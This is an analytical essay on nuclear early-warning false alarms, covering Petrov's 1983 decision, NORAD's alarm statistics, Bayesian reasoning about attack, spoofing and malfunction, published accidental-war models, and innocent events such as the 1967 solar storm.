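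Petrov said the alert was so strong and clear that it made him suspicious. A real launch in plain view would be expected to pass the checks too, so this was a good reason only if real launches usually failed a few of them and Petrov knew it. He may have known whether they did. According to Podvig, the satellites flew until 1981 on a track from which they were most likely watching American test launches in California, so the Soviet specialists probably had real missile plumes for comparison.

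### Testing Petrov's reasons

Petrov gave several other reasons over the years. Their value depends on what else the alarm might have been:

| Reason | If a small real strike had been under way | If someone had faked the satellite data | Did it need inside knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only five missiles | It would have misled him | It would have exposed only a small fake attack | No, his training covered it |
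| A new and unreliable system | It would have misled him | It justified doubt but did not point to the cause | Yes |
| A suspiciously perfect alert | It would probably have misled him | It might have helped | Yes |
| Observers saw no missiles | It would have held if their view was clear | It depends on where the false data entered | Partly |
| Radars saw no missiles | Worthless at five minutes, strong after about fifteen | The same, unless the radar data were false too | No |

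#### Only five missiles

Petrov had heard many times in training that an American attack would be massive, because it would have to overwhelm Soviet defences in one blow. He reasoned that nobody starts a war with five missiles. This was a judgement about American strategy, and it would have failed if the five missiles had been launched by accident or without authorisation, or if they were the start of a larger attack. The launches appeared over a few minutes, and he decided soon afterwards.

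The count was also incomplete. Oko covered only the missile bases on American soil, and Podvig explains that its designers deliberately left out submarine-launched missiles. If American submarines had fired at the same time, Petrov's screen would still have shown five missiles.

He was also lucky that the system reported so few launches. Forden thinks that if the reflections had looked like hundreds of launches, the Soviet Union might have launched its own missiles by mistake. The rule that a real attack would be massive would then have made the false alarm more convincing. Anyone faking an attack could exploit the same rule by simulating a large number of launches.

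#### A system he distrusted

Petrov told Hoffman that the system was "raw" and that the authorities had rushed it into service. Other sources support him. The system had gone on full combat duty only in 1982. By Podvig's count, only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Eleven of the first 31 destroyed themselves, because each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground. Votintsev, who had no obvious reason to criticize his own forces, admitted in Pozdeyev's volume that the system's performance left much to be desired.

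Petrov knew these weaknesses from working on the system. He was deputy head of the department that handled its combat algorithms and spent most of his time adjusting its software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He had also helped design and install the facility, according to an obituary in TIME.

But the satellites' record mostly shows that they stopped working early, which is a different fault from reporting missiles that aren't there. The software problems were more relevant, and so were earlier false alarms elsewhere in the Soviet warning network, if *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* is right about them. It reports that in January 1978, staff at a radar station near Irkutsk set off an attack warning by running a missile simulator while preparing for a visit from a senior Party official.

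Petrov's distrust of the system also weakens his argument that five missiles were too few for a real attack. If Oko was too crude to trust when it showed five missiles, it might also have missed fifty others. An officer who dismisses every alarm from a bad system will also dismiss a real one.

#### Nothing on the observers' screens

Petrov told the BBC that a separate group of operators had reported to him that they registered no missiles. They were only a support service, and the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer. The BBC calls them "satellite radar operators", which seems to confuse two jobs. Podvig describes small wide-angle telescopes on the satellites that gave operators an additional view of the Earth in visible and infrared light. The group that reported to Petrov was probably watching those images.

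The absence of a flame in the satellite's pictures was the best evidence against an attack that the officer could have had in the first five minutes, since a real missile's flame ought to have been visible. But the pictures came from the same satellite as the alarm, so they were not fully independent evidence. Glare might also have hidden a real flame, because the line between day and night crossed the scene. Inserting false launches into the computer on the ground would not have changed the pictures, but someone who controlled the satellite's transmissions could have falsified both the pictures and the alarm.

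Petrov described the observers thirty years after the event, and Hoffman's 1999 article doesn't mention them, so it is hard to know how much they influenced Petrov at the time.

#### Nothing on radar

Hoffman reported that the lack of radar evidence was another factor. Dual phenomenology relies on radar to check the satellites, but the lack of radar evidence early in a missile's flight could not show that the alarm was false. According to Forden and colleagues, the Soviet radars could give up to 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. A missile from Montana would therefore have come into radar view only about halfway through its flight.

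Petrov decided in less than five minutes. The radars would not yet have detected real missiles, so the lack of radar detections was no evidence either way. About ten minutes later, while he was still waiting to see whether he had been right, the continued lack of detections became strong evidence that the alarm was false.

The Soviet Union had also built radars that bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches in America almost at once. They could have helped the officer much sooner if they had worked well. The one in the Far East had been on duty since June 1982, but Votintsev recalled that it detected American launches reliably only in favourable conditions.

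#### Even odds

Petrov later put the odds at 50-50 and said he was never sure. That seems about right given what he knew after five minutes, but he reported a false alarm to his superiors with more confidence than he had. If the attack had been real, his report could have used up some of the time they had left. Confirming a false alarm, however, would have backed a computer's mistake with a human judgement. The radars would show whether missiles were coming with around half the flight still to go, so wrongly dismissing the alarm would have been easier to correct than wrongly confirming it.

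Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues would have raised the alarm, because they were career soldiers trained to obey and he was the only one with a civilian education. Nobody can test that claim. Votintsev and Sobinov confirm that the satellite data were false and that Petrov said so, but the only evidence for his reasons and doubts is his own account, given many years later.

### The inquiry and the unfilled log

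The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, ordered an inquiry. According to Votintsev in Pozdeyev's volume, General Valentin Varennikov of the General Staff led it, with Votintsev and Anatoly Savin as his deputies. Votintsev's forces operated the system and Savin was its chief designer, so both had something to lose from the result. Votintsev blamed the alarm on the unfinished program and wrote that Ustinov accepted the inquiry's report without questions or sanctions. According to Hoffman, programmers then rewrote the software that was supposed to filter out reflected sunlight.

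Yevgeny Gavrilin, an officer from the defence ministry's procurement side, describes a less orderly investigation in the same volume. For three days and nights, with hardly any sleep, Votintsev's side blamed the equipment while the designers' side blamed the crew. They had almost no records beyond some telemetry, and the satellite was still in orbit, so nobody could examine it. Gavrilin feared that the better debater would win and that the real cause would stay hidden.

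He argued that the error occurred when the satellite's view crossed the line between day and night and the light dazzled its instruments. He wanted engineers to collect data on many such crossings and adjust the program to allow for them. Votintsev agreed very reluctantly.

Gavrilin may have been describing a different alarm. He gave no date, named another chairman and remembered Savin being on leave, whereas Sobinov recalled Savin coming to the bunker. If it was the 1983 alarm, the investigators settled on its cause largely by argument, with little recorded evidence to test their conclusion.

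Petrov's own log was one of the missing records. He said that his superiors praised him at first, but that the investigators then pressed him on why he had not written everything down during the alarm. He replied that the telephone and the intercom had taken up both his hands, and that he had no third one to write with. This was a fair answer, because the procedure relied on the busiest person in the room to keep a written record when he was least able to.

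Accounts differ on whether Petrov was punished. In 1999 Hoffman wrote that he was neither punished nor rewarded. In 2013 the BBC reported that he was officially reprimanded a few days after the alarm for mistakes in the logbook. Both could be true if Petrov didn't count a reprimand over paperwork as a punishment. Sobinov mentions no reprimand, and recalls that Votintsev criticised nobody that night and later said Petrov had acted competently.

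Petrov believed that the investigators wanted a scapegoat. In a 2004 interview that Russia Matters quotes, he suggested that nobody rewarded him because official recognition would have forced others "to take the rap" for the fault, probably including influential scientists who had designed the system.

### How near was a launch?

Whether Petrov saved the world, as he became famous for doing, depends on what his superiors would have done if he had confirmed the alarm, and specialists disagree about that. Blair (2014) writes that the Soviet Union followed the United States in adopting launch-on-warning, which allowed it to fire its missiles on satellite and radar evidence before any enemy warhead had landed. If so, a mistaken confirmation could have helped start a nuclear war.

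The opposing view is that Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. An alarm could at most have led the General Staff to issue a preliminary command readying forces to retaliate, and the Soviet Union would not have launched missiles until nuclear weapons had exploded on its soil. At least three levels of command stood between Petrov's bunker and any such decision. Podvig's technical history supports this view to some extent. He finds that the Soviet Union never had a warning system that could detect every kind of launch, and concludes that warning had a rather limited role in its nuclear operations. But a state can adopt a risky policy even with poor equipment, so the gaps in coverage don't settle whether Soviet planners would have waited to absorb an attack.

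The Russian officers also disagreed about whether war had been narrowly avoided. Sobinov dismissed that story as political speculation meant to make Russia look dangerous and to justify more outside control over its nuclear forces, but he offered no evidence for that motive. Votintsev, his former commander, wrote that it was not hard to imagine the decision the country's leaders might have faced.

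The political situation made the alarm more dangerous. In November 1979, relative calm between the superpowers had given American crews a reason to doubt their warning. But in September 1983, Soviet pilots had just shot down a Korean airliner and, according to a former CIA analyst whom Hoffman cites, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was preoccupied with a possible surprise attack.

Even so, a Soviet launch that night was unlikely. The alarm showed only five missiles, it came from a single kind of sensor, and the radars would have contradicted it about halfway through the supposed flight. A false alarm showing hundreds of missiles would have been much more dangerous. Hoffman could not establish what the Kremlin's top leaders did during the alarm, so it remains unclear whether any of them had to make a decision.

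## How much should one more indicator change the odds?

Petrov put the odds of an attack at 50-50 after weighing several reasons, some much stronger than others. Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much each new piece of evidence should change a belief.

Intelligence analysts have experimented with Bayes' theorem for decades. According to the CIA's *Theorem for Prediction*, the agency's Office of Current Intelligence used the rule in 1967 to simulate how analysts had made predictions in recent crises. The CIA's *Bayes Theorem for Analysis* argues that most intelligence estimates are too descriptive to reduce to odds, but that warning of an attack is an exception because the analyst is comparing one hypothesis with another.

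For each explanation, the rule needs the prior, which is how probable the explanation was before the evidence arrived, and the probability of the evidence if the explanation were true. Dividing the second probability for one explanation by the second probability for another gives the likelihood ratio. If the ratio is 1, the evidence doesn't help distinguish the two explanations, however alarming it looks.

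### A worked example

Suppose a reading comes in during a crisis. Before looking at the details, the officer on watch puts the probability of attack at 1%, spoofing at 1% and malfunction at 98%. All the numbers in this example are invented. For simplicity, "malfunction" here includes misidentified events such as sunlight and space debris.

The reading turns out to show a mass launch. The officer thinks that a real attack would produce such a display 95% of the time, and that someone faking an attack would produce one 90% of the time. Only 5% of malfunctions would look like this, because most of them involve a single object. The officer then multiplies each prior by the matching probability:

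- Attack: 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095
- Spoofing: 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.0090
- Malfunction: 0.98 × 0.05 = 0.0490

These add up to 0.0675. Dividing each by that total gives about 14% for attack, 13% for spoofing and 73% for malfunction.

The mass-launch display has made an attack fourteen times as likely as before, but malfunction is still the best explanation. The display is 19 times as probable in an attack as in a malfunction, but malfunction started out 98 times as probable as an attack, so it is still about five times as probable. Someone who looked only at how often the display appears in an attack (95%) and in a malfunction (5%) would badly overestimate the danger.

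The officer now turns to the radars. The table gives three things they might report, with the result in each case:

| Evidence | Its probability under attack, spoofing, malfunction | Attack | Spoofing | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-launch display alone | 0.95, 0.90, 0.05 | 14% | 13% | 73% |
| Display, then independent radars confirm it | 0.95, 0.20, 0.01 | 80% | 16% | 4% |
| Display, then radars confirm it through the same suspect processor | 0.95, 0.60, 0.50 | 23% | 14% | 63% |
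| Display, then independent radars see nothing | 0.05, 0.80, 0.99 | 1% | 13% | 86% |

Independent confirmation is very strong evidence against a malfunction, with a likelihood ratio of 95. It is much weaker evidence against spoofing, because the officer assumed that someone able to fake the first display would also fake the radars one time in five.

If the radars detect nothing, an attack is nearly ruled out, and the officer can cancel the alarm with some confidence. But the result gives little help in deciding whether to call an engineer or a counter-intelligence officer, because the probability that the radars detect nothing is similar under malfunction (0.99) and spoofing (0.80).

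The 0.05 probability of radars staying silent during an attack assumes that they are working and that the missiles have had time to come into view. Five minutes into the Soviet alarm of 1983, silence was about as likely whether or not real missiles were on the way, so the ratio was close to 1.

### When two indicators share a weak point

The second and third rows of the table differ only in the route the radar data takes. If the data passes through the suspect processor, the estimated chance of an attack is 23% rather than 80%.

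Both rows apply Bayes' rule, but they use different probabilities for the second indicator. The officer should use one that takes account of what the first indicator has already shown. If a faulty processor has just shown a false mass launch on the satellite display, it could easily show one on the radar display too. The officer puts that chance at 50%, whereas separate equipment would have had a 1% chance of making a matching mistake. The likelihood ratio between attack and malfunction therefore falls from 95 to 1.9. When a common-cause failure could produce both indicators, the second adds little to the evidence from the first.

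When two displays depend on the same suspect processor, an officer can learn more from a disagreement between them than from a match. A fault that produces false missiles can make both displays match, but it is less likely to erase real missiles from one of them. On the same invented numbers, radar data that came through the suspect processor and showed no missiles would still reduce the chance of an attack to under 2%. Disagreement would no longer be more informative if the processor were also dropping real tracks.

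One remedy is to use equipment that is unlikely to fail in the same way. After the faulty chip of June 1980, NORAD switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, as Harold Brown told President Carter in his U.S. Department of Defense memorandum. The switch left NORAD without some of the displays it used to assess an attack in detail. Brown added that all the command centers would now receive the same information. Disagreement between the posts' screens had been one of the signs that exposed the fault in June, and a new error upstream would now look the same everywhere.

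### Where the prior comes from

The obvious place to look for a prior is the record of earlier alarms. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979 and 78 called to judge a possible threat to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 and 69. Marsh obtained a longer series from NORAD:

| Year | Routine conferences | Conferences on possible threats | Threat Assessment Conferences |
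|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, duty officers held 999 conferences about possible threats, and none of the threats was an attack. One common way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened is to start by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update on each occasion when it could have happened and didn't. After 999 conferences, this method puts the chance that the next one concerns a real attack at about 1 in 1,000.

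That figure is less reliable than it looks. Conferences on possible threats became six times as common between 1977 and 1983. Marsh attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for convening a conference. Looser criteria would lower the share of conferences that concern an attack without making an attack any less likely.

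The record is even less helpful about spoofing. A successful fake might have been recorded as an unexplained malfunction, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that successful fakes are rare.

The counts are more useful for estimating the probability of the evidence. In 1979 and 1980, NORAD's computers produced four false displays of hundreds or thousands of missiles, and duty officers held 227 conferences on possible threats. This suggests that fewer than 2% of false indications look like a mass launch, compared with the 5% in the worked example. Using 2% raises the chance of an attack after the display alone from 14% to 25%, so a crew should take such a display more seriously when false ones are rarer.

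#### Letting the crisis count

The prior should also rise in a crisis, though it is hard to decide by how much. According to RAND, analysts generally assume that the risk of nuclear use, accidental or otherwise, is higher during a conventional conflict.

NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence (reports about the enemy's intentions), according to Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993), which Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) quote at length in their *Appendix and Supplement* on inadvertent nuclear war. Positive signs from any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair warned that in a serious crisis the intelligence would already be positive, so one sensor's false alarm could provide the second sign needed. Marsh's stricter rule, which required two families of sensors, probably describes calmer times.

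Bayes' rule justifies taking tension into account, but not giving it the same weight as radar confirmation. If tension raises the priors for both attack and spoofing from 1% to 10% in the worked example, the mass-launch display alone makes an attack 42% likely. With the original 1% priors, adding independent radar confirmation made an attack 80% likely.

Barrett and colleagues also quote Blair as writing that NORAD worried about sabotage, and in a crisis would have counted an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack. A working radar that detects nothing is strong evidence against an attack, but this rule would have treated the loss of that radar as evidence for one. A single power failure or software fault could therefore have produced both of the signs that NORAD required, by blanking one sensor and putting false missiles on another.

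The Russian system may loosen its checks in a similar way. Sources that Barrett and colleagues cite suggest that a satellite signal may matter less once forces are on high alert. They also suggest that radar data alone can set off a missile-attack signal, although the radars must then track the target for longer and meet stricter criteria.

### What the published models calculated

Most published models estimate how often false alarms would lead to war, assuming some rule about when leaders launch. They don't estimate how likely an attack is given what the screens show, which is the question the officer faces.

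Marsh compared two such rules. Under launch-on-warning, as she defined it, the United States would fire some of its missiles after a warning from one family of sensors. Under launch-under-attack, which she described as American policy at the time, it would wait for warnings from two families.

She counted the six Threat Assessment Conferences in NORAD's figures as false alarms over six years, or one a year. (The table covers seven years, but this makes little difference.) Under launch-on-warning, one false alarm could be enough to start a war, so she took one year as the lower bound on the expected wait for an accidental war. She called it a lower bound because the alarm would also have to last long enough to persuade a President to act on low confidence.

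Under launch-under-attack, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least three minutes, the time needed to carry out a launch order. For land-based missiles with a 30-minute flight, the second alarm would have to begin within 27 minutes of the first. Marsh assumed that false alarms arrive independently and at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). The chance that another arrives within a time *t* is then 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate. For short times this is close to λt. At one alarm a year, λt is 27 minutes divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which gives an average wait of about 19,467 years for such an overlap. For submarine-launched missiles, where the second alarm would have to begin within nine minutes, she got about 58,400 years.

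Marsh was cautious in one respect, since she counted any two false alarms as a pair, even if they came from the same family of sensors. But the huge numbers depend almost entirely on the assumption that the alarms are independent. If one false alarm in a hundred came from a fault that affected satellite and radar data together, a double alarm would occur about once a century. In November 1979, a single leak of test data put a complete attack on NORAD's screens.

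She also treated the six cases as too similar. She wrote that the sensor site had no indication of a launch in any of them. That fits the computer faults, but in October 1979 a radar was tracking something, and in March 1980 the Soviet missiles were real. All six alarms also came between 1978 and 1980, with none in the next three years, which would be unexpected if the rate were constant.

#### Alarms that take too long to resolve

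Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey reached much gloomier results than Marsh from the same NORAD figures. In a 1984 study that Marsh criticised, they used a computer simulation and queuing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Alarms arrive at random and each takes time to resolve, so a new one can arrive while the crew is still dealing with the last. In their model, war begins if an alarm is still unresolved when the country must use its missiles or lose them.

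They counted every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Marsh objected that NORAD didn't use the term that way, and that crews settled most of these cases by routine checks. By 1983 there were 255 such conferences a year, whereas Marsh counted one false alarm.

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) applied the false-alarm data to a crisis in which both superpowers had adopted launch-on-warning. They estimated a chance of about 50% that a long crisis would produce a false alarm serious enough to set off a nuclear strike.

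The time available matters far more than the number of alarms. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett and colleagues used the earlier team's work to assume that crews resolve an alarm in about three and a half minutes on average. If resolution times vary as they assumed, an alarm has about a 0.3% chance of remaining unresolved for 20 minutes, roughly the time available to decide how to respond to a land-based missile. It has about a 40% chance of remaining unresolved for three and a quarter minutes, their most likely figure for the decision time when a submarine-launched missile is aimed at the United States under launch-on-warning. This helps explain why Wallace and colleagues wanted the superpowers to dismantle weapons with short flight times.

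Marsh was right that her opponents' definition exaggerates the danger in normal times, but the definition is more reasonable in a severe crisis. Under the NORAD rule that Blair described, an ordinary single-sensor alarm could then count for much more than usual. The 50% figure also depends on both countries being ready to launch on warning and on a long crisis happening. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely such a crisis was.

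Barrett and colleagues tried to fill that gap. They assumed about one American-Russian crisis every 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days, and combined that assumption with the conference counts for 1977 to 1983. Their median estimate was a 0.9% chance per year that one country would launch in response to a false warning, with a 90% range of 0.02% to 7%.

Some of their inputs rest on very little evidence. They had only one case from which to estimate the chance that leaders in normal times would launch after a false warning reached them. In that case, a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995, but Russia did not launch. Under their method, one such case still gives an average launch probability of one in three. They acknowledged that inputs of this kind are probably too high, and that including other dangers missing from the model would raise the result.

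### Dismissing a real attack

An officer who always blames the equipment will usually be right, and will also miss the only alarm that matters.

The classic case is the radar report before Pearl Harbor. As War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* recounts, two American privates, George Elliott and Joseph Lockard, were practising with a mobile radar in Hawaii on the morning of 7 December 1941. They saw a blip that suggested more than 50 aircraft, 137 miles away. Lockard checked the equipment, found no fault and reported the blip to headquarters, which told him the aircraft were friendly B-17 bombers. The aircraft were actually part of a Japanese force of 353 that went on to attack the American fleet.

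Lockard had dealt with the possibility of a malfunction, but headquarters then mistook a real attack for a harmless event. Friendly bombers were a sensible first guess in peacetime, but that guess also had to account for the largest group Lockard had ever seen on his screen. Headquarters seems to have relied on the prior and given little weight to the size of the blip.

The radar was only one of the missed clues. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* applies Bayes' rule to another, the Japanese fleet's radio silence, which American analysts misinterpreted. Silence may mean that nothing is happening or that someone is hiding, so how much it should change the odds depends on how much more likely it is in one case than in the other.

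War on the Rocks argues that today's watch officers could repeat the mistake because few of them believe in a surprise nuclear attack. Their exercises generally begin with political friction and a rising alert level, so crews get little practice at recognising an attack they don't already expect.

Even someone who reasons correctly can need a lot of evidence to change a strong belief that no attack is coming. In a later essay, quoted at length in Outside the Beltway's *The Logic of Intelligence Failure*, Blair used Bayes' rule to argue that analysts typically need ten or twenty successive reviews before their beliefs match reality. Someone who initially puts the chance of an attack at 1 in 10,000, and receives reports that are each twice as probable in an attack as otherwise, needs 14 of them before an attack becomes the more likely explanation. A political analyst may get 14 reports over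 several months, but a warning crew has only a few minutes, so it needs indicators that each change the odds by far more than a factor of two.

#### What repeated false alarms do

Brown told Carter in June 1980 that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". It is partly rational to discount a source that keeps being wrong, so telling crews to stay alert would not have been enough.

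Suppose that after a run of faults, half of all malfunctions produce a mass-launch display, rather than the 5% assumed in the worked example. The same display would then raise the chance of an attack from 1% to only about 2%, and the crew would be right to give it little weight. But independent radar confirmation would still raise the chance to 57%. The crew would be wrong to distrust the radars too, because the radars had given no reason for it.

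Finding a fault returns the probability of an attack to roughly what it was before the display appeared. The fault explains the false display, so the display is no longer evidence of an attack. In a crisis that probability might be 1%, so an attack is still possible. The worked example doesn't show this because it treats the three explanations as mutually exclusive. It would need a fourth row for an attack that arrives during a malfunction.

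### Why some warnings can afford to be wrong

Marsh wrote that any policy that lowers the chance of missing an attack raises the chance of acting on a false alarm, and vice versa. This is true for a fixed set of evidence. A new independent sensor can reduce both errors, but how the system combines its sensors still matters a great deal.

Two independent sensors might each detect 95% of real attacks and each give a false indication 1% of the time (again, invented figures). If the system requires indications from both, it detects about 90% of attacks and gives a false indication 0.01% of the time. If it requires only one, it detects 99.75% of attacks but gives a false indication about 2% of the time. War on the Rocks reports that insiders who work on nuclear-explosion detectors use the term "silent sensor syndrome" for the way a system reports fewer real events as more sensors have to agree.

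Requiring both indicators to agree is a poor tradeoff if one fault can trigger both falsely (a common-cause failure). The rate of simultaneous false indications could then be close to 1%, a hundred times the rate calculated for independent failures, and the system would still miss one attack in ten.

The right threshold depends on what people will do with the warning. Acting makes sense when the probability of an attack is greater than F ÷ (F + M), where F is the harm from acting on a false alarm and M is the harm from failing to act in a real attack. The threshold is 1% if failing to act in a real attack is 99 times as bad as acting on a false alarm, and 90% if acting on a false alarm is nine times as bad as failing to act in a real attack.

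This is why commanders in a war zone can accept more false reports than the defenders of North America. SI 534-16 calls this approach "assured" warning, according to Hayes. War-zone reports are mainly meant to let troops protect themselves, and troops who take shelter unnecessarily lose only a few minutes of work. The instruction's terms reflect the same priorities. Missing a real missile is a "mission failure", whereas reporting one that doesn't exist is only a "false report", which the unit can cancel.

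A false warning of a nuclear attack on North America could contribute to a nuclear launch, which nobody can cancel. At the 14% probability of attack in the worked example, troops should already be in shelters and bomber crews could reasonably start their engines, but a President should not be close to deciding to launch. Radar confirmation raises the probability to 80%, which is still below a 90% threshold.

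A single warning system can therefore use different thresholds for different actions. Hart and Goldwater report that after the false alarms of June 1980, Strategic Air Command stopped alerting its bomber and tanker crews on every indication of attack. Under most conditions, its duty officer first had to compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors. This check delayed alerts slightly in order to avoid some needless ones.

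Minor and dangerous false reports are harder to separate in a war zone, because the reports that send people to shelters also support attacks on the enemy's launchers. A mistaken strike on a nuclear-armed country would do much more harm than a few minutes in a shelter. Hayes also warns that the two warning systems share components, so an error in one could affect the other.

### Can anyone know the prior?

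An obvious objection is that nobody knows the prior probability of a nuclear attack. No country has ever launched nuclear missiles at another, so there is no frequency to measure. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, which treats probability as a degree of belief, acknowledges that thin evidence may make the figures "fuzzy". It then raises the question of whether that fuzziness should itself affect a decision with such high stakes.

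Hellman, who applies engineering risk analysis to nuclear deterrence, points out that the usual techniques are hard to apply here because crises vary in severity, whereas a cooling pump either works or has failed. It can be hard to say which of two crises was more dangerous. Published estimates of the probability of war are also quite uncertain. In *What Are the Odds?*, Lundgren (2013) used Bayes' rule to calculate that the expected probability of a nuclear war over the previous 66 years was greater than 50%. That is about 1% a year, close to the figure from Barrett and colleagues, but Lundgren included conventional wars and crises that escalate as well as false alarms, so the two figures don't confirm each other.

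The best reply is that an officer can't avoid having a prior. NORAD's rule that any two of three signs were enough implied one, even if nobody wrote it down, and so did the decision at Pearl Harbor that the aircraft must be friendly. Writing the prior down at least lets other people challenge it. Hellman adds that an estimate can be useful even if it is accurate only to within a factor of ten or a hundred.

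An officer can also test how much the prior matters. The table below repeats the worked example with three different priors for attack, setting spoofing equal to attack each time, and gives the resulting chance of an attack:

| Prior for attack | Display alone | Independent radars confirm | Radars confirm through the same processor | Independent radars see nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 15% | 0.4% | 0.01% |
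| 1 in 100 | 14% | 80% | 23% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 42% | 83% | 55% | 4% |

Two officers whose priors differ by a factor of a thousand would still agree that an attack is unlikely if independent radars see nothing. They would disagree sharply after a confirmation that came through the suspect processor, because it would barely change either officer's estimate. Independent confirmation would outweigh a prior of 1 in 100 but not one of 1 in 10,000.

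The other probabilities in the example are also guesses, though engineers can improve some of them. They can test how often a faulty processor produces matching errors and count how often sunlight resembles a launch, but they have no comparable way to measure what a person faking an attack would choose to show. That matters most in the bottom row of the table, where silent radars make an attack unlikely but leave spoofing as the most likely explanation, at 62%.

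## What changes when someone may be faking the data?

Unlike a failed chip, a person faking data chooses what the crew sees and can tailor it to the crew's checks. Evidence that would normally point to a fault is therefore weaker when deception is possible, because someone may have planted it.

There is no publicly documented case of anyone spoofing a nuclear warning system. This doesn't prove that it has never happened, because a government that was fooled, or caught someone trying, would have good reasons to keep quiet. The public record does include innocent events that officials suspected were hostile, and researchers have studied how to tell faults from attacks in other equipment.

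### The checks of June 1980 against a deceiver

American crews rejected the false data of June 1980 because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers made no sense and the command posts' screens disagreed. Whether those reasons would hold against a deceiver depends on what the deceiver wants the crew to believe:

| Reason for disbelief | Deceiver imitates an attack | Deceiver imitates a fault | Deceiver hides a real attack behind apparent faults |
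|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors detect no missiles | Holds, unless the sensor data are false too | Correctly shows that there is no attack, but not why the data are false | Working sensors would show the attack, if the crew still believes them |
| Numbers follow no sensible pattern | Fails, because a deceiver would choose sensible numbers | Misleads the crew about the cause | Dangerous, because nonsense on the screen encourages the crew to ignore real data |
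| Command posts see different numbers | Fails if the false data enter before the routes to the posts divide | Misleads the crew about the cause | Dangerous, because the post with the true picture may look like the faulty one |

The sensor check is the hardest to defeat. A deceiver would have to make satellites and radars show the same missiles, with radar tracks appearing at the right time and place for the launches the satellites had reported. Even the realistic false attack of November 1979 failed this check.

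The other two checks are much weaker because a fault is easier to fake than a consistent attack. Anyone who can alter one display can make it disagree with the rest, but faking a consistent attack requires control of every display or of some point that feeds them all. A crew should therefore give more weight to agreement between separate systems than to signs of a fault. This is awkward because crews have usually relied on signs of a fault to stay calm.

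If a deceiver imitates a broken chip perfectly, the likelihood ratio between malfunction and spoofing is 1, so by Bayes' rule the data on the screen can't help the crew tell them apart. More readings of the same kind won't help either. The crew needs evidence that the deceiver could not tamper with or did not think to fake.

One of NORAD's repairs after June 1980, as Hart and Goldwater recorded, was to add a cyclic redundancy check, a number calculated from a message's contents and sent with it. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, and a mismatch shows that the message changed on the way. A chip that randomly turns zeros into twos after the first calculation will almost always produce a mismatch. But the calculation isn't secret, so a forger could supply the correct number. Protection against forgery requires a check that depends on a secret key, and even that can't detect false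 data that entered the message before the check was calculated.

An intruder who fakes a malfunction can do harm even if the crew correctly concludes that no missiles are coming. Engineers would replace a working part while the intruder kept access to the system, and the crew would learn to expect bad data from it.

### A real attack after false data

Hart and Goldwater raised a related problem, although they were writing about errors, not deception. They asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack that followed false data. They also questioned whether anyone could write a checklist for every scenario, and whether training gave controllers the right balance between following a checklist and using their judgement. They left both of these questions open.

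If a real attack had come during the false alarm of 3 June 1980, officers would probably have noticed it, but they would have had to reverse their recent judgement that the warning was false. False numbers appeared on and off for 18 minutes, and a missile fired from a submarine 1,000 miles away would have needed only about 12 minutes to arrive. A whole attack could have landed while officers were still telephoning each other about bad data. The satellites and the Pave Paws radars would have shown it on the direct feeds at all four posts, and officers were already using those feeds to reject the false numbers.

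A land-based attack would have been harder to confirm. NORAD eventually switched off its output to the other posts, which was a sensible way to stop the false data but also cut off their only source of data from the Arctic radars. If Soviet missiles had been on the way, the other posts could have seen the launches by satellite but would have had to get radar confirmation by telephone.

Deception doesn't seem to have come up in the senators' inquiry. They attributed NORAD's occasional stray data to random failures and ruled out "external stimuli", probably meaning anything the sensors had picked up. NORAD had kept no records of such errors before June 1980, so nobody could have checked the older ones for interference.

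War on the Rocks describes two ways an enemy could exploit a warning crew's habits. The enemy could cause false alarms in advance, so that operators who have been embarrassed before hesitate to declare a real emergency. It could also offer a harmless explanation, for example by persuading operators that a high-altitude nuclear explosion was a meteorite. Both methods would exploit reasoning that is normally sound, because an enemy who knows how crews weigh evidence can supply the false alarms or the explanation.

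Nearly all odd readings have innocent causes, so the risk does not justify treating every fault as the start of an attack. A crew that suspected an enemy behind every odd reading would also be dangerous, as the following cases show.

### Three innocent events that looked hostile

#### The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, the radars in Alaska, Greenland and England that watched the Arctic for Soviet missiles seemed to be jammed, meaning that an enemy was overwhelming their receivers with radio noise. Military commanders regarded full-scale jamming of warning sensors as a potential act of war. At least a few bomber crews hurried to their aircraft, according to EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks*, and in an attack they would have had less than 15 minutes to take off.

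The noise came from the sun. *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues, 2016) reconstructs the episode from scientific records and the recollections of people involved. Solar flares that day produced one of the strongest bursts of radio waves ever recorded. Nobody was measuring solar noise at 440 megahertz, the frequency the radars used, but instruments at 606 megahertz measured a record level and one at 184 megahertz went off its scale. Knipp and colleagues conclude that the burst was almost certainly extreme at 440 megahertz too.

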